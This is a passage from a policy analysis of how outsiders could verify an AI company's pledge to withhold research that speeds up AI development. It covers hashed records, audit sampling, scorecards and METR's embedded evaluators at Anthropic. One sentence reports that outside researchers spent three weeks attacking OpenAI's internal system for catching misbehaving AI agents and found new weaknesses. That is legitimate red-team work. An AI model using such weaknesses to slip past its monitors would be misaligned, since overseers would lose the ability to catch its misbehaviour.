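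Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* to find out why. After correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, they attributed about half of the variation in scores to individual opinion. Scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but they did among rejected ones, so the reviewers could recognise weak work but could not tell which of the good papers would matter. Identifying the good papers that will matter is the more important skill for a publication panel if Hobbhahn and Chan are right that a few papers have most of the impact.

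The comparison is a little unfair to a panel at an AI company, because conference reviewers judge novelty and importance largely by taste, whereas a panel can ask engineers to run the method and measure the saving. That test makes the first of the six questions much less subjective, but it doesn't help the panel estimate the chance that a rival already has the method. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement as the goal, since two committees that simply counted references would agree perfectly and be wrong.

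A company could repeat the NeurIPS experiment by sending some of its own papers to two panels. It would need a rule for cases where they disagree. In 2014 NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee wanted, which makes sense for a conference because accepting a weak paper does little harm. A publication can't be undone, so a company worried about the pace of AI development would hold any paper that either panel wanted to hold. If each panel alone would hold a quarter of the papers, and the two disagreed as often as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, the company would hold about 37% of its papers instead of 25%.

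## How outsiders could check compliance

A promise not to publish methods is in one respect easier to check than a promise about models, because a paper that broke it would be public. If a company promised not to publish training methods and then posted a new optimizer online, rivals would try the code within days and somebody would point out the promise. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic can see what day it actually starts pretraining a delayed model.

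A publication clause gets harder for outsiders to check as it becomes more flexible. To check a six-month delay, they need the date the authors submitted their draft, which only the company has. To check a threshold based on a method's gain, they need a fair measurement of that gain. If a panel can make exceptions, they need to know whether it made one.

### What stays out of sight

Outsiders don't see the papers that a company holds back, so a company that withholds ten strong methods looks the same as one that discovered nothing. They also don't see why a panel cleared a paper for publication. Methods can also spread through private conversations, hiring and business deals. If a rival's next model improved as a result, outsiders couldn't trace the improvement to its source.

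Someone checking compliance has to verify separately that the company published nothing the clause covers, that it reviewed its papers, and that it had sound reasons for its decisions. A company could skip every review and still, by luck, publish nothing important. It could also review every paper on time and clear most of them for bad reasons.

| Instrument | Nothing covered was published | The review took place | The reasons were sound |
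|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders read every paper | Good evidence for papers and code, if they can measure the gain | No evidence | Only if the company prints its reasons |
| Published review statistics | No evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
| Time-stamped commitments to files | No evidence | Proof that a file existed on a date | Only after the company opens the file |
| Whistleblower channels | Can expose a breach but not rule one out | Can expose a sham review | Sometimes |
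| Independent scorecards | Only breaches that are already public | Only what the company discloses | Little evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | Some evidence, including on private exchanges | Good evidence | Some evidence, within the limits of their access |

### Reading everything the company publishes

A university group or a nonprofit could list every paper, code repository, patent application and technical blog post by a company's staff, and test the ones that seem to make training cheaper. Testing would cost more than listing, and the results can mislead. Measurements of the Muon optimizer's gains differ so much that honest testers could disagree about whether publishing it breached a clause with a 1.5-fold threshold.

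The company could attach a short summary of the panel's record to each paper. Readers could then repeat the company's measurement and would notice any paper without a summary. But they would find a breach only after rivals also had the paper.

Outsiders also need to know which version of a commitment was in force at the time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company's 2023 policy had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and that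 the new policy lacked them.

The two sides still disagree about what the change amounted to, but a journalist could find it because Anthropic keeps its old policies online. The main version history did not flag the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. A company with a publication clause should keep a similar archive, because otherwise it could raise the threshold a week before a paper appears without outsiders noticing.

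Outsiders would learn a little more if the company published yearly figures on how many papers its researchers submitted, how many the panel cleared, delayed or refused, and how often it made exceptions. If the company reports 400 submissions and no refusals, the panel may be approving everything, or researchers may have learned not to submit papers it would refuse. If it reports 40 refusals, some of those papers may describe dangerous methods and others embarrassing findings of the kind that Google DeepMind's researchers complained about. Figures covering several years are more useful. If refusals drop to zero in the year a company falls behind its competitors, outsiders can at least ask why. The company should not break the figures down too finely, though, because rivals could infer from a dozen delayed papers on ordering training data that the topic is worth pursuing.

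### Dating a file without showing it

A company can prove that a document existed on a certain day, without revealing its contents, by publishing the document's hash that day. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the file, or find a second file that gives the same string. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as scrambled letters in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

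For a publication clause, the procedure would be as follows:

1. When authors submit a paper, the company puts the draft in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes it, so that the date is public.
3. When the panel decides, the company does the same with the decision and the reasons.
4. If it later releases the paper or has to answer an auditor, it hands over the files with their random numbers, and anyone who has them can recompute the hashes.

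The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival could write out "approved" and "refused" in the company's standard form, hash both, and see which one matched the company's hash.

A company with many files can publish one string for all of them. It hashes each file, then hashes the resulting strings in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. To prove later that one file out of 60 was in the set, it reveals only that file and six strings, because six rounds of pairing are enough for up to 64 files.

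A dated public hash of a paper's file would show when a six-month delay began, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. It would also let researchers prove that they had an idea first, so they would lose less by waiting. But a hash can't show that the file is accurate or complete. Authors could submit a half-written draft to start the delay early, although readers would see this when the company revealed the file. The company could also hash two decisions, one approving a paper and one refusing it, and later reveal whichever suits it. A numbered list with one decision per paper would make that harder, but it would not reveal papers that the company never entered.

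### Staff who report a breach

Employees are most likely to notice a private exchange of methods or a panel that approves whatever it receives. A reporting channel can reveal such problems, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The more strictly a company separates its projects, the fewer employees can notice a breach.

How well the law protects an employee who reports a breach may depend on which company document contains the clause. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to comply with its own published safety framework. If the clause is part of that framework, breaking it could violate the law, and an employee who reports it would have a stronger claim to protection. In a separate company policy, the clause might be only a promise. Anthropic, for example, has both a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, and a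 Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to comply with the law and another that states what they actually intend to do.

### What scorecards measure

Several groups have graded AI companies on their promises. The closest precedent for a publication clause is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

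A zero in the study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with that score may have guarded its model weights very well without disclosing how. A company that withheld its methods but published nothing about its reviews would probably also get a zero. The study is therefore good evidence that companies did not publicly account for their promises, but much weaker evidence that they broke them.

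Broader scorecards have a similar limit. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. Each overall grade combines tests, published policies, governance and the reviewers' judgement, so keeping or breaking a single promise about publication would hardly change it. METR's *Featured Research* lists a comparison of twelve safety policies, but that comparison covers what companies have written down and not whether they do it.

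Some scorecards would penalize a company for following a publication clause. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, including several on how they built their models, so a developer that stopped describing its training methods for safety reasons would lose points. That is fair in an index of transparency, but anyone who wants to reward restraint needs a separate scale that gives points for explaining how the company decides what to withhold.

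### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could see what the other checks miss. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. He said their job includes checking that a company keeps its safety commitments and examining both its finished models and how it trains them. Checking compliance with a publication clause would fit that description.

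Six METR employees now have laptops and office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

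Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. A month later, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described a similar arrangement at OpenAI as a promise. OpenAI has given outsiders access for shorter projects. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The result was useful, but three weeks of access to one system is much less than a continuing presence.

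Critics say the access falls short of what the companies promised. thezvi thinks the commitment has not "entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that both companies choose their own reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They will read only a fraction of what the company produces. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell answers that banks have had whole teams of examiners for decades.

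Model architecture is off limits to Anthropic's independent evaluators, as are customer data and legally privileged information. The exclusion of architecture is the most important gap for a publication clause. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share architecture after an internal review when the stakes justify it. New architectures may be among the methods whose advantage grows most with scale, so evaluators may normally be unable to assess the papers on which a panel most needs checking.

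### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A separate METR project, which began before the embedded team arrived, provides the best evidence of what outsiders can establish with deep access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Excerpts from the report published by thezvi show that METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, years of data on the efficiency of training methods, and figures on computing and headcount. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases refused to provide relevant data.

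In this investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of progress had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that figure very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, because people answer such polls quickly and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's.

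Outsiders could not have produced these numbers. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that outsiders had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October. It also lists an unreleased model from 2022, which may be the early Claude that Anthropic has said it held back.

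METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it knew. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is the project's most encouraging result for someone designing a check, because METR published a correction that the company had not made itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR also compared the findings with Anthropic's scaling policy and thought the company had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

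The public can't check most of this. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR concedes in its summary, available in German translation as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence can also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

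Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that explaining the speed-up in detail would hand others "a roadmap" and make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

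Anthropic gave this reason in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research, and in 2026 it applied the same reason to someone else's report. The 2026 case is better evidence of current practice than the old sentence on the company's website. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have redacted for safety alone.

An outsider who sees the full text can sometimes judge whether a company's redactions are justified. METR (2025) reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse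 questions. An auditor would have to make the same kind of judgement about a panel's reasons for clearing a paper. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section also relied substantially on evidence that was not public, and METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It could lose that access if it published a critical review, so its willingness to publish one counts in its favour.

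### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a company's panel cleared 60 papers in a year and kept a file on each. Three of the decisions were wrong, and nobody knows which. An auditor has time to read 30 files and draws them at random. The sample misses all three errors only if every one of them is among the 30 unread files:

(30/60) × (29/59) × (28/58) ≈ 0.12

So the auditor has about an 88% chance of reading at least one wrongly decided file, but nothing on the file marks it as wrong. Suppose the panel cleared a paper because it mistakenly thought the main rival already had the method. The auditor, who doesn't know what the rival has either, may well agree with the panel's argument. Even expert committees disagree about many papers, so an auditor who reaches a different conclusion hasn't necessarily found an error.

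The table gives the chance that the auditor finds at least one of the three errors, assuming the auditor recognises each one independently with the probability shown.

| Files read | Sample contains an error | Finds one if recognition is 80% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 35% | 23% | 14% |
| 30 | 88% | 79% | 58% | 39% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 88% | 66% |

If a company has made mistakes in three of its 60 files, an auditor who recognises half the mistakes has to read all 60 to do about as well as one who recognises every mistake and reads 30. If the first auditor reads only 30, there is a 42% chance of finding nothing, and the company could then announce a clean audit despite the mistakes.

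An auditor can also object to decisions that were right. A sample of 30 contains on average 1.5 wrong decisions and 28.5 right ones. If the auditor recognises half of the wrong ones and mistakenly objects to a tenth of the right ones, the result is about 0.75 justified objections and 2.85 unjustified ones. Nearly four out of five objections would be mistaken, so the company needs a way to answer objections before anyone publishes a count of them.

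A better design would have the auditor read every file in which engineers measured a large gain and only a random sample of the rest, because a wrong decision about a minor paper does little damage. The company should publish a hash of the complete set before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't rewrite a file once it knows which ones the auditor will read.

Even a perfect review of the clearance files would miss a paper that has no file. Comparing the files with the outside list of publications can reveal such papers. If outsiders count 70 papers by the company's staff that year and the panel has 60 clearance files, the company needs to explain the other ten. Some may have been exempt, and others may never have gone to the panel.

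### The auditor as another leak

An auditor who understands a secret method well enough to judge it can also leak it or have it stolen. How much this adds to the risk depends on how many people already know the method. By the calculation Conjecture uses for its own secrets, five people who each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret have about a 5% chance of a leak between them. Adding six equally reliable auditors would raise that to about 10%. If 1,000 employees already know, six more make hardly any difference. The objection is therefore strongest for a new discovery that only a small team has seen.

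Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that held several companies' unpublished methods would attract more capable attackers.

The best reply is that the auditor seldom needs to see a secret method. Under a commitment about pace, the harmful mistake is to clear a paper that the company should have withheld, and publication makes that paper's method public. The auditor can read the published paper alongside the panel's record. That record may contain confidential material, such as guesses about what rivals know, but it doesn't have to describe any unpublished method.

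Withheld papers are more sensitive, but an auditor has to look at some of them to find out whether the panel blocked work because it was embarrassing. The topic, the measured gain and the panel's reasons will often be enough. When they aren't, the auditor can read the draft on the company's machines and take nothing away. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already includes binding agreements and an information barrier inside METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. A company could also ask auditors not to work for a competitor for a year afterwards.

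If a clause only delays publication, the audit can be delayed too. If the auditor examines this year's files a year from now, most of the methods will already be public or out of date, so a leak would do little harm. This doesn't work for a permanent prohibition, because the files stay sensitive for as long as rivals lack the methods.
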